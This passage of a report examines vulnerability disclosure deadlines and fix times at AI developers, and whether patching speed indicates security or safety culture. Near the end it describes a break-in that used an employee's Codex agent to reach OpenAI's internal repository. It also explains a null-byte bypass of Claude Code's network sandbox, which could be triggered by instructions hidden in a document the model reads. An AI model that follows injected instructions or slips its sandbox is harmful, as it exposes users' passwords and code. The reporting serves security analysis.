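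The dollar figure should not be applied to every flaw. Dividing $0.86 billion by 0.63%, the more exact estimate, implies an average market value of roughly $137 billion, so very large companies must dominate the average. The researchers also found their announcements by searching national newspapers and industry sources, which favours flaws that made news. Companies now publish so many advisories that few of them can move a share price. A vendor in 2026 may therefore fear a damaging headline about one flaw but feel almost no pressure over dozens of others.

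Publication probably makes vendors faster. Arora and colleagues' result fits both the share-price study and the behaviour of vendors that put Project Zero's reports ahead of others. The size of the effect today is much less certain, because all the measurements above are more than twenty years old.

### From 45 days to 90, and down to 30

The people who found flaws in software first disagreed over whether to give vendors any time to fix them before publishing. Some reported flaws privately, while others posted them straight to Bugtraq, a public mailing list, hoping to force vendors to write safer software. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a compromise and began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, with exceptions for unusual cases. Telang and Wattal note that an industry group, the Organization for Internet Safety, recommended giving vendors 30 days.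 The shortest of the new AI-era deadlines is also 30 days.

Project Zero set a 90-day disclosure deadline when Google founded it in 2014. In 2021 it began waiting a further 30 days to release technical details if the vendor fixed the flaw in time, so that users could install the patch. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement names the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but gives no technical details.

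Willis explains that the trial is mainly meant to warn companies that build the affected component into their own products. Customers and journalists can see the early notice too, so it may put some pressure on the original vendor. So far, the trial has not obviously made fixes faster. Fixes took longer in 2025 than in 2021, but Project Zero had meanwhile moved towards chips and their drivers, where repairs involve more parties.

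Anthropic will make a larger change, cutting its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two main reasons. The first is that AI models can now help write fixes, so repairs need not take as long as they did when people worked alone. The second is that when one model can find a flaw, someone else using another model is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw may not stay secret for 90 days.

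If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic also aims to go to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. The window for flaws already under attack remains seven days. For flaws that nobody can repair in a month, such as those in critical infrastructure or a shared technical standard, Anthropic says it will agree a timeline with the vendor. The new limits don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

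Anthropic acknowledges that the deadline may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to send guidance with each report, to include a patch or workaround where possible, and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending one project a large batch. It also offers free code scanning to critical open-source projects. This help should make fixes easier at the same time as the deadline discourages delay, so if fixes do speed up in 2027, it will be hard to tell which was responsible.

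So far, Anthropic has not strictly enforced even its 90-day deadline. By mid-November 2026, some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overloaded volunteers, but a deadline speeds up fixes only if vendors expect the finder to enforce it. Fixes from that period don't show how maintainers behave under a firm deadline.

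OpenAI's disclosure policy relies on discretion rather than fixed deadlines. OpenAI introduced the policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), arguing that coordinated disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. Under the policy, OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor can't be reached, or the vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence.

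A vendor dealing with OpenAI therefore faces the threat of public disclosure but no set deadline. This gives maintainers time for difficult repairs, but outsiders can't count missed deadlines. OpenAI also decides case by case whether a vendor is being diligent, so it might give a large business partner more time than a small project. With a fixed deadline, outsiders can check whether the finder treats all vendors alike.

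### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The fullest public account of a hard case concerns PHP, an open-source language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) describes how the work went, including the parts that reflected badly on the Foundation.

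A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. Someone suggested that an attacker might exploit it, but nobody had found a way. The security team drafted several fixes, but all had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing the wrong one, so the work stalled and restarted over months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources.

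On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to run code on a server through the same underlying problem. OpenAI also reported that problem the same day. Fixing it became the top priority for everyone who worked on security at the foundation, and they eventually worked around the clock, including weekends. The release came 71 days after the first report.

PHP's time to fix was 71 days by the usual measure, which is unremarkable for widely installed software, but about two years counted from the first signs. The usual measure starts when someone reports a flaw, so it can miss the period in which an organisation already suspects a problem and no outsider is pressing it to act. That earlier period is probably more interesting for judging safety culture. In this case, the public knows about it only because the foundation chose to describe it.

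Proof that the flaw was exploitable ended the stall. In the model's terms, the team's estimate of the harm from delay jumped. The foundation had also expanded its security work in the preceding months, and the extra staff helped. The same people worked extremely hard once they knew what the flaw could do, so it would be unfair to attribute the delay simply to indifference. But an organisation that needs a working attack before it can choose between imperfect repairs has a real weakness, and a 71-day figure doesn't reveal it.

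The case also supports one of Anthropic's reasons for a shorter deadline, that undisclosed flaws no longer stay secret. Two groups reported the same cause on one day, and a third, the security firm Wiz, followed on 24 August. The case gives less support to the claim that fixes can now be made faster. According to the timeline in Daubois (2026), *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the developers opened the proposed fix for review on 25 September, 45 days after the first report, and were still changing it on 18 October. A strict 30-day deadline would have run out on 10 September. PHP would have had a strong case for an exception, but this is also the kind of flaw that is most dangerous to keep secret for long.

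On 20 October, two days before the planned release of the fix, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack. The maintainers moved the release up to 21 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they didn't publish the fix immediately because distributors, who package PHP for most users, were still preparing their versions. Publicity can do little to speed up a repair that is nearly finished, and here it mainly left users less time to prepare. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

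People still disagree about whether the flaw should have been kept secret until the agreed date. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. The software distributor Chainguard shipped fixes before the agreed date, and its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't withstand scrutiny and that Chainguard was wrong to release early. If attackers knew about the flaw by 17 October, each day of waiting left users exposed without a patch, but if they didn't, an early fix risked revealing it to them.

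The PHP security team did this work while also handling many other reports. Since 1 July it had published 15 CVE entries and gone through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors, one of whom has to read each report before the team gives a verdict. For such a team, a deadline on one flaw can delay the fix for another. A finder who imposes deadlines will get its own reports fixed sooner, even if the team fixes no more flaws in total.

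OpenAI, which helped coordinate the response, has since proposed a five-stage process for such cases. Maintainers would decide who gets early warning, and the participants would revisit the timetable if the flaw leaked or the repair stalled. OpenAI has not decided how long a flaw should stay secret, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that it is asking maintainers and researchers for their views.

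### Twelve hours in India

Governments have begun to set deadlines as well. India's national response team, CERT-In, expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already exploiting them. It allows one day for exposed critical flaws and five days for high-severity flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* links the rule to the speed of attackers. In the article, the head of security at the drug company Bayer said that vendors now see attacks about six hours and 40 minutes after a patch comes out, whereas defenders used to have seven to ten days.

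CERT-In's 12-hour limit is less strict than it looks next to Anthropic's 30 days, because the two mostly apply to different work. Anthropic's limit gives vendors time to write and release a fix. CERT-In's mainly applies to organisations protecting the systems they run, often by installing a fix that someone else has written. An AI developer with a hosted chatbot does both jobs, so it can't attribute delays in fixing its own code to a supplier.

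Critics of the Indian rule worry that companies will rush. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security company Vulners told Infosecurity Magazine that time zones and approval chains make such deadlines hard to meet in a global organisation, and that the deadlines may encourage rushed fixes. For example, a company could skip tests to meet a 12-hour limit.

### Pressure and habit

How fast a developer fixes a flaw under a disclosure deadline shows how it responds to pressure. To learn about its habits, an outsider needs to know how long it takes to fix similar flaws in the same product without a deadline. If it takes 25 days with a deadline and 90 without one, much of its apparent diligence is due to the finder's deadline. If it takes about 25 days either way, it is more likely to be fast by habit.

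Similar times may just reflect a fixed release schedule, though, which can put both kinds of fix out on the same day. Report quality can also distort the comparison, as it may with Chrome's faster response to Project Zero.

The timing of fixes within the deadline also helps show whether the deadline made the developer faster. A developer that finishes most repairs in the first month of a 90-day window is probably working at its own pace. A cluster of fixes in the final week suggests that the deadline is prompting them and that the developer would be slower without one. The best evidence would come from flaws that a company's own staff discover, since no outsider is waiting for those fixes. Companies rarely publish the dates for these, and PHP's stalled repair suggests why they might prefer not to.

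Another test of AI developers that report flaws to others is whether they accept the same terms themselves. Google largely does, since Project Zero gives Google's own products no extra time and publicly lists the deadlines they miss. A company that lets its researchers embarrass its product teams gives up some control over its image, which is better evidence of commitment than a policy statement.

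OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for others, so it is consistent in promising outsiders only a prompt acknowledgement and no date for a fix. Anthropic is more open to criticism, because its November announcement applies the 30- and 45-day limits to flaws that Claude finds elsewhere but sets no matching limit for flaws that outsiders find in Anthropic's own products. Yet Anthropic argues that AI makes faster repairs possible, which should be most true for a company that has some of the strongest models and far more money than a volunteer project. Anthropic could remove doubt about its consistency by telling outside researchers that they are free to publish after the same 30 or 45 days.

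## Does fast patching predict fewer breaches or a better safety culture?

If a developer fixes flaws quickly even when nobody is threatening to publish them, an outsider might conclude that attackers are less likely to break into its systems, or even that it handles the dangers of its models with care. Researchers and insurers have tested something close to the first conclusion on thousands of organisations. The evidence on the second comes mostly from refineries, hospitals and power stations, because so few companies build the most capable AI models.

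### Forecasting break-ins from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what an outsider can observe over the internet. They collected more than 1,000 reports of incidents, such as defaced websites and stolen data, from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. For comparison, they drew random samples from about 2.9 million networks, nearly all of which had no reported incident.

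The team described each network with 258 measurements. Five recorded poor maintenance, such as the share of web certificates that browsers would not trust. Nearly all the rest came from blacklists of internet addresses that send spam, host fake login pages or probe other networks. The team trained a program on the earlier incidents and tested whether it could predict the later ones.

The program flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Because incidents are rare, most flags are false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 organisations will have an incident. The program would flag 900 of those 1,000, along with 9,900 of the other 99,000, so only one flagged organisation in twelve would have an incident. A flag would still raise the estimated risk from 1% to about 8%, which is useful to an insurer with thousands of customers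 but is weak evidence about any single company.

The forecast depended about twice as much on how long an organisation's bad periods on the blacklists lasted, and how often they returned, as on how much bad activity there was. When limited to one type of measurement, the program forecast best with the type that included these patterns. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and procedures change more slowly than the threats it faces. If so, the speed of a clean-up reflects fairly lasting traits of the organisation.

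But cleaning up an infected machine is different from patching a flaw. Only one of the five maintenance measurements concerned a missing patch, on servers that look up internet addresses. It was taken once, in February 2013, so it could not show how quickly the flaw was patched, and it contributed less than 5% of the forecast's total weight.

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) compared botnet infections, which let criminals control machines remotely, with outward signs of poor security at nearly 37,000 organisations throughout 2015. File sharing by employees had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the number of infections per employee. The other signs had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.18 in the expected direction, and a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in ranks.

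The sign closest to patching was faulty encryption software, which includes well-known bugs that an update would remove, but it was one of the weak signs. Organisations with no infections had slightly more of these faults than organisations with some, and the researchers could not firmly explain why. When they analysed each industry separately, only file sharing worked consistently as a sign, so a measure that works for banks may not work for AI developers.

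Edwards and colleagues think that the faults and the infections have a common cause, which they call security immaturity. They don't argue that an expired certificate lets criminals in. If there is a common cause, an outside observer can still use the faults as an indicator, since an indicator doesn't have to cause what it predicts. But a company could fix the faults and remain just as easy to attack.

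### The insurance broker's evidence

The strongest evidence on patching itself comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Its *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022) compared ratings from the security company Bitsight with the broker's claims records for 12,000 organisations, covering almost 16,000 company-years between 2018 and 2021. An incident meant an attack that led to an insurance claim or notification. The incident rate was 2.35%, which implies roughly 375 incidents.

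Fourteen of Bitsight's measures had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. "Patching cadence", which combines how many of an organisation's systems have important known flaws with how quickly it patches them, had the strongest. The study took each rating at the start of the year and counted incidents during that year, so the incidents could not have caused the bad ratings. In a separate Marsh McLennan ranking of security practices, patching high-severity flaws within seven days scored almost the same as running advanced protection on laptops and servers.

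Companies in the lowest band of Bitsight's overall rating were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those in the highest. If 1.5% of the highest-rated companies had an incident in a year (an invented figure), about 7% of the lowest-rated would. That difference is a good reason for insurers to charge the lowest-rated companies a higher premium, but about 93% of those companies would still have no incident that year.

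Both companies have a commercial interest in this result. Bitsight sells the ratings, and Marsh McLennan arranges insurance that insurers price partly with such data. Marsh McLennan kept its claims records from Bitsight, which made it harder for Bitsight to influence the analysis. Bitsight's publicity was less careful about the sample size. Stone's *New Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Bitsight Analytics and Cybersecurity Incidents* describes an analysis of data "across 365,000 organizations", but that is the size of the data set Bitsight supplied, about thirty times the number of organisations in the comparison with claims.

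The other two studies also have commercial ties. Edwards and colleagues used Bitsight's data, and Jacobs worked at Bitsight at the time. Two members of the 2015 team were affiliated with QuadMetrics, a firm in the same business. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and three teams with different data reached broadly similar conclusions. But a company that sells security ratings has little reason to publish a study showing that the ratings have no predictive value.

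The broker's published method also does not describe any adjustment for an organisation's size or industry. A large company has more machines to patch and more ways for an attacker to get in, so size alone could produce part of the correlation.

### Installing a patch and writing one

These studies mostly concern organisations that install other people's patches and whose own systems stay exposed until they do. A vendor that is slow to write a patch leaves its customers exposed, even if its own network is well secured. None of the three studies measures how long a vendor takes to write a fix or counts break-ins at a vendor's customers.

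The findings apply most directly to how quickly an AI developer updates the operating systems and software libraries it gets from others, which outsiders can rarely observe in detail. They apply less well to how quickly it fixes flaws in its own products. Among those products, they apply best to hosted services, where an unrepaired flaw in the developer's code also leaves its own servers open to attack. For a coding tool that runs on customers' laptops, they apply only by analogy.

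A developer that patches slowly is probably somewhat more likely to suffer a breach. Fast patching alone is weaker evidence that a developer is secure, because attackers can also use stolen passwords or bribe an employee, which patches don't prevent. These studies offer only indirect support for the claim that fast vendors have fewer breaches than slow ones.

### Texas City

It is harder to tell whether good security work implies good handling of other risks, and an accident in the oil industry gives reason for caution. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a processing unit. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

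The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in a 2007 report that the very low rate of personal injuries at BP's Texas City refinery had given the company a misleading picture of its process safety, meaning its control of fires, explosions and toxic releases. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined all five of BP's US refineries and reported the same year that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was managing the risk of major accidents acceptably.

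The two risks have different causes. Handrails, gloves and training prevent many common injuries, but preventing an explosion depends on things like working instruments, sound equipment and managers who investigate warning signs. So a company can become very good at preventing falls without getting any better at keeping liquid inside a tower.

Like common workplace injuries, vulnerability reports arrive often, are mostly minor, and are handled by a specialist team using a standard procedure. A severe failure of an AI model would be rare, and preventing it might depend on whether an executive delays a profitable launch. An AI developer could therefore have an excellent record of handling vulnerabilities and a poor one of preventing severe model failures. The comparison with injuries is imperfect because a single vulnerability could also let someone steal a powerful model, whereas a worker's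 fall at a refinery rarely causes an explosion.

Even at Texas City, an outsider who knew how long safety problems had stayed open would have had good reason to worry. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the unit's vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in the years before the explosion, and BP had not fixed the underlying problem. Key instruments on the tower were faulty on the day of the explosion. The Baker panel found that BP had sometimes failed to deal promptly with process safety problems that its own audits and investigations had identified.

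The industry drew a similar lesson. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, a guide to process safety indicators whose examples include the completion of process safety action items. Refineries still cared how promptly people fix things, but they focused on the equipment and procedures that prevent explosions. How quickly an AI developer repairs its chat app is less closely tied to the danger that worries outsiders than those measures are to explosions.

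### When better teams report more errors

Counts of problems can make a well-run team look unsafe. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units with staff surveys about leadership and teamwork. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors.

Edmondson argued that more mistakes came to light in those units because nurses were more willing to talk about them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and found large differences in openness that matched this explanation. The study covered only eight units, however, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. It shows that a high error count can accompany good management, but not how often it does.

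*Trends in Healthcare Incident Reporting and Relationship to Safety and Quality Data in Acute Hospitals* (Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009), a later study of English hospitals, had similar results. Hospitals that reported more incidents also tended to have better safety culture scores in staff surveys, but there was no apparent link between reporting rates and death rates. A hospital's incident count is therefore some evidence of its willingness to report, but it may be very little evidence of how safe its patients are.

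Counts of published vulnerabilities have the same problem. If one developer publishes 60 of the 100 flaws in its products and another publishes 20 of 200, the first looks three times as bad by advisory count, although it has half as many flaws and is far more open about them. The count also depends on how many people use the product and how much the developer pays outsiders to look for flaws. An AI developer with hardly any CVE entries may write secure code, or it may run everything on its own servers and publish nothing.

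This problem affects time to fix less than a raw count, but it still matters. A developer that invites more reports may take longer on each fix because its engineers have more to do, and the reports it attracts may also be more difficult. A developer that invites fewer reports could have a shorter average because it hears only about the simplest flaws.

The breach studies may suffer from the same bias. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations seldom announce incidents voluntarily, so their program learned to recognise organisations with reported incidents. In the broker's data, a company that notifies its insurer of every attack looks worse than one that keeps quiet. If well-run companies both report more attacks and patch faster, the data would understate the link between fast patching and fewer breaches.

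### The case for general habits

There is still a good argument that security work and wider safety work depend on the same habits, such as accepting bad news and finishing repairs after attention has faded. Managers who punish people for reporting bad news in one department probably do so in others.

Some of the insurance broker's other research fits this argument. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. A rehearsal concerns what to do after an attacker gets in, so it shouldn't do much to keep one out. One plausible explanation is that organisations which bother to rehearse are also careful about other things. (Rehearsals may also expose weaknesses that the organisation then repairs.)

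Research on safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much their organisation really values safety, provides broader support. Researchers usually measure it with staff surveys. *Safety Climate and Injuries*, a 2010 review of earlier studies by Beus and colleagues, estimated a correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and later injuries. Organisations with better climates tended to have fewer injuries, but the correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

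The same review found a slightly stronger correlation, −0.29, when the survey came after the injuries. Accidents may therefore explain part of the link by damaging employees' confidence in their employer. Someone who surveyed an AI developer's staff just after a public scandal could easily mistake low confidence caused by the scandal for a cause of it.

Studies of hospitals and nuclear plants are more relevant here because their outcomes go beyond injuries to staff. Mardon and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Relationships Between Hospital Patient Safety Culture and Adverse Events*, found that among 179 US hospitals, those with better culture scores tended to have fewer patient complications, though only 7 of the 15 relationships they tested were statistically significant. Morrow and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear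 Power Operations*, surveyed staff at nearly all US nuclear plants. Plants with better scores tended to perform better at the time of the survey, but the evidence about later performance was weaker.

Underreporting may hide part of the benefit of a good safety climate. Probst and colleagues (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared construction companies' official injury records with medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate had failed to record 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% at companies with a good one. The official records therefore understated the difference in injury rates between the two groups.

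This research makes it plausible that safety culture exists, that surveys can partly measure it, and that it has some connection to harm. It doesn't show that time to fix measures safety culture, because the researchers surveyed employees and didn't time software repairs. Someone would still have to show that companies or teams with shorter fix times score better on these surveys.

The Baker panel also found that each of BP's five US refineries had its own safety culture, some much better than others, though all five had serious problems. A security team and a model-safety team under the same executives can differ too, just as Google's browser and phone teams fix flaws at different speeds, so one team's habits may not be company-wide.

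### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to an independent measure of AI developers' overall safety practice. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators. The overall scores are averages of those grades, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

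The two indicators closest to fix times cover bug bounties, mainly for model behaviour, and major safety incidents, including how each company responded. The table compares the overall scores with what the bounty grading sheet gives for response times.

| Company | Overall score | Response time on the bounty sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Not specified |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Not specified |
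| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | A promise to fix bugs in a "sensible timeframe" |
| Meta | 1.32 | None given |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No public bounty identified |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No public bounty identified |
| xAI | 0.65 | Triage in about a day, resolution in about three weeks |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No public bounty identified |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No public bounty identified |

xAI is the only company with an actual resolution time, and it has a failing grade. Its figure dates from 2025 and covers ordinary security flaws, since the company excludes model behaviour from its bounty. According to the incident sheet, DeepSeek, which also failed, closed off an exposed database within about 30 minutes of an outside warning. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that a company can respond quickly to a security report and still have experts judge its wider safety work as very poor.

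The incident sheet contains a few other times. For example, one company can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but that figure doesn't show how long real repairs took. Neither sheet ranks companies by speed, and because the experts chose their own weights, outsiders can't tell whether speed influenced any grade.

According to the index, its focus on practices that can be observed and documented "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", and it is difficult to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The index is therefore an imperfect measure to test fix times against, because a secretive company could score badly on both even if its private work were good.

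Companies that get good grades in one area mostly get good grades in the others. The rank correlation is about 0.98 between information sharing and safety frameworks, and about 0.82 between information sharing and current harms. This pattern could reflect general habits, but one panel graded all these areas, largely from what the companies chose to publish, so it may also partly reflect openness or the experts' general impression of each company.

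The index does give a good reason to measure behaviour. The Future of Life Institute concludes that public statements are an unreliable guide to actual safety practice at several leading developers, and its reviewers found companies whose treatment of whistleblowers didn't match their written policies. A fix date has an advantage over a promise because it records something a company did, even if it concerns only a small part of the company's work.

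### What nine companies can prove

Suppose that someone obtained comparable fix times for all nine companies and ranked them from fastest to slowest. The obvious test would be to compare that order with the order of their safety scores. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the difference, d, between each company's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

With nine companies, the formula simplifies to 1 − (sum of d²)/120. A result of 1 means the two orders agree completely, and unrelated orders give about 0 on average. The correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the squared differences can add up to no more than 36.

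One exception can use up that allowance. Suppose the two rankings match except that the safest company is only the seventh fastest. Its difference of six ranks, squared, contributes 36, and the six companies that each move up one place add another 6, for a total of 42. The correlation is then 0.65, which is not significant. A single company with an unusually slow release schedule could therefore hide a real relationship.

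A study of nine companies would probably miss a real but modest relationship. If the true correlation were 0.34, as in the earlier illustration with three uncertain steps, the study would have about an 11% chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would require nearly 70 companies. There aren't that many frontier model developers, and adding small firms with very different products would create new problems.

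The existing data are even thinner, because the index's sheet lists a bounty programme for only five of the nine companies. With so few, the two rankings would have to agree perfectly for the result to be statistically significant. Repeating the comparison with every edition of the index wouldn't help much, because mostly the same experts would be grading mostly the same companies.

Even a significant result might reflect only the companies' resources. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the highest scores, and they also have far more money and staff than most of the others. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of resources from that of culture.

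None of the studies described here directly tests whether AI developers that fix vulnerabilities faster also have better safety cultures. A more promising test would compare teams inside a large developer. A company with fifty product teams could compare each team's fix times with the results of anonymous staff surveys and with how promptly the team acts on internal warnings about its models. The teams would share executives and a budget, which would remove some of the differences that confuse comparisons between companies. But because every team would have the same executives, the test couldn't show whether fast fixes indicate anything about those executives, who make the largest decisions about risk.

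## How have AI developers handled reported security flaws?

xAI was the only one of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index with a published figure for how long it takes to resolve a security report. Outsiders can judge the others only by what they promise people who report flaws and by a few cases where someone published the dates.

### The terms for reporting a flaw

Most of the large developers take reports through a bug bounty. Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's, HackerOne hosts Anthropic's and xAI's, and Google and Meta run their own. The index identified no public bounty at DeepSeek. OpenAI also accepts encrypted reports of security incidents, but requires senders to share the information "unconditionally", which presumably stops them from attaching terms such as a publication date.

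The known promises about response times are vague. OpenAI's target covers only acknowledging a report, and Google's "sensible timeframe" for fixes could be any length of time. xAI's figures are more useful because they describe what happened to past reports, but an average over resolved reports leaves out any that the company wrongly rejected.

Bounty rules also define which flaws a company will pay for. In October 2025, Google opened a separate programme for its AI products, with rewards of up to $30,000. An attack that makes Gemini unlock someone's front door would qualify, but getting the model to break its content rules would not. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

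Breaking into a company's systems is a crime in many countries, even with good intentions, so researchers rely on a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow the terms of its programme. A researcher who tests a system outside the programme's scope, or publishes without permission, may lose that protection.

OpenAI strictly limits what researchers can publish about the flaws they report. In *URGENT*, a Bugcrowd report about a flaw in ChatGPT, Uzonyi (2026) describes waiting for OpenAI's written approval to publish, even though OpenAI had already fixed the flaw and paid a reward. Until then, Uzonyi could publicly disclose only the submission and the award. Another researcher refused to use OpenAI's Bugcrowd portal in 2025 because of such terms, and contrasted them with Google's practice of letting people publish after a fix.

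A company has good reasons to want control over publication. It may need time to check whether the same flaw exists elsewhere, and a report can contain customers' private data. But a finder who has agreed to stay silent can't set a disclosure deadline, which is one of the few things known to make vendors fix flaws faster. Disclosure terms also affect the evidence on response speed. If one developer lets finders publish after a fix and another doesn't, the first will have many more public dates for reports and fixes, including some that show slow responses.

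### Fourteen hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's fastest well-documented response came after a serious break-in by three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). On 23 July 2026, the researchers began to examine how OpenAI's public help forum handled uploaded images. The forum runs on an open-source program called Discourse, which passed photos in the iPhone's usual format to a decoder called libheif. The forum's copy of libheif had a flaw that let a specially crafted image run code on the server.

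A separate weakness in OpenAI's login system let the researchers get from the help forum, which they already controlled, into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. According to *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), on 25 July they used an employee's Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to open a harmless proposed change in the company's main internal code repository. This let them prove they had access without reading anything sensitive.

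Hacktron reported the flaws through Bugcrowd the same day. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours later and paid $6,500 on 1 September, according to *OpenAI*, The Hacker News' running collection of news reports. Discourse issued its own advisory on 28 July, three days after the break-in, according to 李's Chinese news report *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*. Hacktron published its account on 13 September. As of 19 September, OpenAI had not publicly described the weakness in its login system.

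OpenAI fixed the flaw in fourteen hours, which is excellent, but the circumstances made a fast fix easier. OpenAI ran the login system itself, so customers didn't have to install anything. The proposed change was also in OpenAI's own repository, which left little doubt about how serious the problem was. Almost any company would hurry in that position. The case shows that OpenAI can act within hours once it recognises an emergency, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles reports that are harder to interpret.

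OpenAI's 14-hour figure also starts at the report, so it leaves out how long the login weakness had existed. Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that a competent security programme would have routinely dealt with this kind of problem. Part of the criticism concerns the image decoder, libheif. Its developers had already fixed the flaw, but the change wasn't labelled as a security fix, and the forum's version of the Debian operating system still had the old code. The 14 hours don't include that delay, and it isn't obvious how much of it OpenAI should be held responsible for.

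The forum was outside the scope of OpenAI's bounty programme, and OpenAI said that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Researchers who followed the programme's rules would not have taken this route to the login weakness, but a criminal would have had no reason to follow them. A company can reasonably refuse to invite attacks on software that someone else maintains, but a company with narrow rules can have a good record on the flaws reported to it without ever hearing about some of the worst ones.

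### A report that came after the fix

In Anthropic's best-documented case, the fix came before the outside report. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, has a network sandbox that limits which internet addresses programs running under the tool can contact. A user might allow only addresses ending in google.com. An attacker could get around this with an address that listed the attacker's own site, then an invisible character called a null byte, then google.com. The sandbox checked the ending and approved the connection, but the operating system stopped reading at the null byte and connected to the attacker's site.

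To exploit the flaw, an attacker would still need to get Claude Code to run something harmful, for example by hiding instructions in a document the model reads. The attacker could then use the flaw to steal passwords and private source code.

A sandbox bypass flaw in Claude Code was present from 20 October 2025, when the sandbox became generally available. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic says its security team found the flaw, published corrected code on 27 March 2026 and released it in a new version on 31 March. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, reported the same flaw on 3 April. Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of its own finding.

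Guan published the details on 20 May and complained that Anthropic had issued no CVE for the flaw and had not mentioned it in the release notes. Guan told Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, that the dates were not in dispute. Guan objected that users had relied on a broken barrier for more than five months without being told. Guan accepted that vendors can reasonably differ over CVEs but insisted on an advisory. Anthropic replied that the corrected code was in a public repository, where "anyone can view" it.

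Anthropic's reply is weak because attackers can view the code too, and they have more reason than an ordinary customer to search code changes for flaws. The fix was public for four days before the release, and customers had no notice that an urgent update was coming. An advisory would also have been useful after the release. Installing the new version fixes the flaw, but it doesn't make a password stolen in January safe again, and customers who never learn of the flaw have no reason to change their passwords.

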